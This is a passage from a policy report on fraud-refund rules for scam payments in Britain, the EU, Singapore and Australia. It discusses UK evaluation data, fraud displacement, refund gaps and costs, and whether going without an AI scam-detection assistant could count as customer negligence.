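Sharon Brightwell paid her $15,000 in cash, which even the British rule does not cover. If she had lost it through a domestic bank transfer, that rule would have required a refund of nearly all of it, unless her bank could show that she had been too careless. Singapore's framework would have entitled her to nothing because she made the payment herself, and the EU's new rule would not have applied because the callers did not pose as her bank. In Australia, a refund would have depended on whether a firm had failed in its duties.

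Fault-based rules leave more work to victims, who may have to dispute a firm's account of what it did. They also give a firm little reason to do more than the rules require. A list of duties written in 2024 will not include a defence invented in 2026, but a bank that pays for every fraud has a reason to adopt it. The argument for fault-based rules is that a bank may have no realistic way to stop a customer who insists on paying.

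### Britain before and after

The table shows the main changes Frontier Economics measured. The figures for payments abroad and crypto exchanges compare 2023 with 2025, and the crypto figures are rough. The other figures compare periods before the rule took effect with its first year.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Share of losses that banks refunded | 54% | 65% |
| Scam payments per month | 39,600 | 34,700 |
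| Losses per £1 million transferred | £181 | £116 |
| Annual losses on payments abroad | £21 million | £60 million |
| Annual losses on payments to crypto exchanges | £59 million | £153 million |

After seasonal adjustment, the value of domestic transfer fraud fell by about 21 per cent, or £73 million a year. Victims' share of the losses also fell, from 46 to 35 per cent, so their unrefunded losses fell by roughly 40 per cent. Banks paid out about as much as before, because they refunded a larger share of a smaller total.

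The regulator's figure for refunds is higher. PSR (2026) reports that victims got back 88 per cent of the money in eligible claims, or £316 million, in the 18 months to March 2026. The 88 per cent excludes claims the rule does not cover. Victims made about 438,300 claims in that time, of which 301,500 were eligible, so about three in ten did not qualify.

Banks dispute that fraud is falling. Their trade association, UK Finance, accepts in its *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) that refunds help victims but argues that refunds are not stopping fraud. Its data show that losses rose 19 per cent to £576.4 million in 2025, as Seers (2026) reported for Reuters.

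The figures differ mostly because the two sources date frauds differently. UK Finance counts a fraud when the bank closes the claim, and victims of investment fraud may take 18 months on average to report it, so many of the 2025 claims concern older frauds. Frontier Economics counts a fraud when the payment happens, but includes only losses reported within six months so that it can compare periods fairly. It therefore misses many of the slow investment and romance frauds that take people's savings. Neither set of figures is enough yet to tell whether the rule reduces these frauds.

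A before-and-after comparison also cannot show what would have happened without the rule, because it applied to every bank at once and left no comparison group. Better AI tools for criminals and growth in online payments might otherwise have increased fraud, in which case the rule achieved more than the figures show. Or fraud might have fallen anyway, because banks were already investing in prevention.

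Frontier Economics compared firms and found that the five that had received the most fraud relative to their size cut that rate by 52 to 94 per cent, while the five that had received the least cut it by at most 23 per cent. This fits the theory, since the worst firms had the most to pay. But firms tend to improve after an unusually bad year even without a change in the law.

The interviews are more convincing on this point. One firm expected refunds to cost so much that its chief executive led a review of its fraud controls. The firm called the rule "the main driver behind the investment". Banks have little reason to exaggerate the benefits of a rule that costs them money. A stronger test would compare personal accounts with those of larger businesses, which the rule does not cover, at the same banks before and after October 2024.

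Some fraud probably moved to payments that banks do not have to refund. Losses on payments abroad were fairly stable from 2020 to 2023, then rose by £39 million. If the rule caused all of that rise, the increase would offset more than half of the £73 million fall. Losses through crypto exchanges were already growing before the rule took effect. The domestic total already includes many of these losses, so subtracting their increase as well would count many of them twice.

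In Mexico, displaced thieves targeted other owners. A scammer can instead keep the same victim and switch to a payment the liability rule doesn't cover, by telling the victim to open a crypto account. Banks lose nothing on such payments, so they have less reason to stop them.

### Who still misses out on refunds

Refunds still depend on which bank a person uses. After the rule took effect, the share of losses refunded ranged from 21 to 94 per cent between firms. Some of that range comes from differences in record-keeping and in the frauds customers encountered, but firms also treated customers differently. They classed victims as vulnerable in 2 to 38 per cent of claims, and one firm rejected over a quarter of claims for lack of care while others rejected none on that ground.

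The £100 excess matters most to people with small losses. Someone who loses £5,000 may get back £4,900, but someone who loses £120 may get back only £20. Firms that had not joined an earlier voluntary refund scheme applied an excess in 93 per cent of cases, compared with 53 per cent among firms that had.

Victims also have to claim a refund. In a January 2025 survey that Frontier Economics cites, only 24 per cent of consumers knew about the rule and only half of victims sought a refund. If British victims resemble the Americans in Raval's study, those who don't claim will come disproportionately from poorer and minority areas.

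The £85,000 cap has mattered little so far because more than 95 per cent of the money in eligible claims falls within it. It would matter far more in the United States, where losses above $100,000 make up most of the money that older people report losing. A cap of £85,000 (about $114,000) would leave at least 44 per cent of the losses they reported to the FTC in 2025 uncovered, before excluding losses paid in cash or cryptocurrency.

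### Carelessness, blocked payments and costs

One objection is that people who expect a refund will stop being careful. British banks rejected about 3 per cent of claims for lack of care in the first 18 months, and the share fell to 2 per cent in early 2026. Claims from customers proven to have only pretended to be victims made up 0.5 per cent of the money claimed.

This evidence is weaker than it looks because rejections depend on how banks apply the exception, and some banks told Frontier Economics that they find it hard to use even when they think a customer was careless. Three-quarters of consumers did not know about the rule, so it could hardly have made them careless. The figures show that refunds did not cause a rush of reckless payments in the first 18 months, but people may behave differently once they all expect a refund.

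Refunds also give banks a reason to block legitimate payments. The British controls have mainly delayed payments abroad or to crypto exchanges, and payments involving suspected criminals' accounts or customers who may be vulnerable. Use of the main transfer system kept growing, but a migrant whose bank keeps stopping the money they send home would barely affect that total. The regulator had predicted that delays would cost consumers £6 million to £25 million a year, but the evaluation did not estimate the actual cost.

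The EU text includes some protection against this. According to the Council of the EU (2026), a bank should not treat a payment as fraudulent just because it is unusual. The bank must normally contact the customer before refusing a payment, and must explain how to challenge a refusal. The contact requirement does not apply to instant transfers, which must arrive within ten seconds. For those, a bank may have to rely on an automated judgement, which involves the same trade-off between missed frauds and false alarms as an assistant's.

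A bank can also avoid refunds by refusing to serve the customers most likely to need them. Suppose an account earns a bank £50 a year, but its elderly owner has lost money twice and the bank expects to pay £80 a year in refunds. The bank would gain £30 a year by closing the account. Special protection for vulnerable customers increases this incentive because it leaves the bank fewer grounds to refuse a refund.

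Firms and other groups warned Frontier Economics that banks might stop serving riskier customers, but the evaluation does not count closed accounts, so the warning remains untested. To discourage banks from dropping these customers, the EU text requires strong evidence of fraud before a receiving bank has to return a payment. EU law also gives legal residents a right to a basic account, but someone who has to switch banks can still go weeks without a working account.

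Firms may pass the cost of protection on to their customers. Frontier Economics puts the extra cost of prevention and administration at £44 million to £56 million a year, or about £1 per British adult. Refunds came to about £250 million in the year to March 2026, or roughly £4.50 per adult, but banks were already paying about that much before the rule. Most firms could absorb the change, though at one firm the increase in refunds equalled 2.6 per cent of revenue.

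How banks spread the cost matters more where losses are larger. In the earlier example, the average retiree lost $200 a year and the average low-paid worker $40. If a bank with equal numbers of both refunded everything and charged everyone $120, the average worker would pay $80 more than they got back, mostly to cover richer people's losses. Capping each refund at $5,000 would cut the charge to $70 and the worker's excess payment to $30. The worker might still accept that price for protection against losing most of their savings. The actual British amounts are far smaller.

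Making only banks pay may also give the incentive to prevent losses to the wrong industry. About 69 per cent of British cases begin on online platforms and account for 30 per cent of the money lost, while the 12 per cent that begin with calls and texts account for 31 per cent. Banks recover only 16 per cent of the money in refundable claims, so criminals keep most of it even when victims get a full refund. A platform could prevent the loss by removing a fake advert, which is a good reason for the Australian approach of covering all three industries.

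### Could going without an assistant count as negligence?

As AI assistants become common, a bank might argue that a victim who did not use one was careless and should get no refund. No rule or public proposal in Britain, Singapore, Australia or the EU appears to make this a ground for refusing a refund, so it is an open legal question.

The British test of caution covers how customers respond to warnings, report fraud and cooperate with the bank, and does not require them to own any particular tool. The EU text is less definite. It describes gross negligence as "a significant degree of carelessness" and lists factors to consider, such as how sophisticated the fraud was and whether the victim had fallen for the same type before. The list does not mention AI assistants, but the Council of the EU makes clear that it is not exhaustive. The text also encourages the European Banking Authority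 to write guidelines, which could settle whether lacking an AI assistant counts towards gross negligence.

Older cases show how a new safety device can change what counts as careful. In 1932 the American judge Learned Hand held tugboat owners liable for barges lost in a storm because their tugs lacked working radios, which would have received a weather warning, even though most tug owners had not yet fitted radios. In the 1970s English courts began to reduce compensation for people injured while not wearing a seat belt, years before wearing one became compulsory.

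Hand later proposed comparing the cost of a precaution with the expected harm it would prevent. By that test, the retiree would be careless not to buy an $80 assistant that would prevent $100 in losses, but the worker could skip it without being careless because it would prevent only $20. But gross negligence requires much more than failing a cost comparison. A court would also have to consider whether the person could use an assistant, and whether they had good reason to refuse one that listens to their calls.

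The bank's argument would become more persuasive as more people got assistants. If 95 per cent of customers had one, going without might look reckless, but many of the remaining 5 per cent would have old phones, poor memories or no one to help them. They would lose their refunds because they had no assistant, leaving them with neither protection. The case is harder when a phone comes with a free detector that is switched off, because owners need only turn it on, but many do not know it is there.

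Owning an assistant could also weaken a customer's claim for a refund. If the assistant's records show that it warned the owner, a bank could treat the customer as having ignored a warning. The household that gets about 30 false alarms a month would then risk losing its refund for ignoring a correct one. If an agent makes the payment itself, a bank might argue that the scammer deceived the software, not the customer, and that a rule protecting deceived consumers therefore does not apply.

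Lawmakers could prevent much of this by stating that refunds do not depend on whether a customer owns or uses a defensive tool. The EU text already voids contract terms that make it harder for consumers to prove their case, but that may not stop a bank from arguing in court that a customer should have used one. A bank that wants its customers to have an assistant could supply one at its own expense, which would save it money if the assistant cost less than the refunds it avoided.
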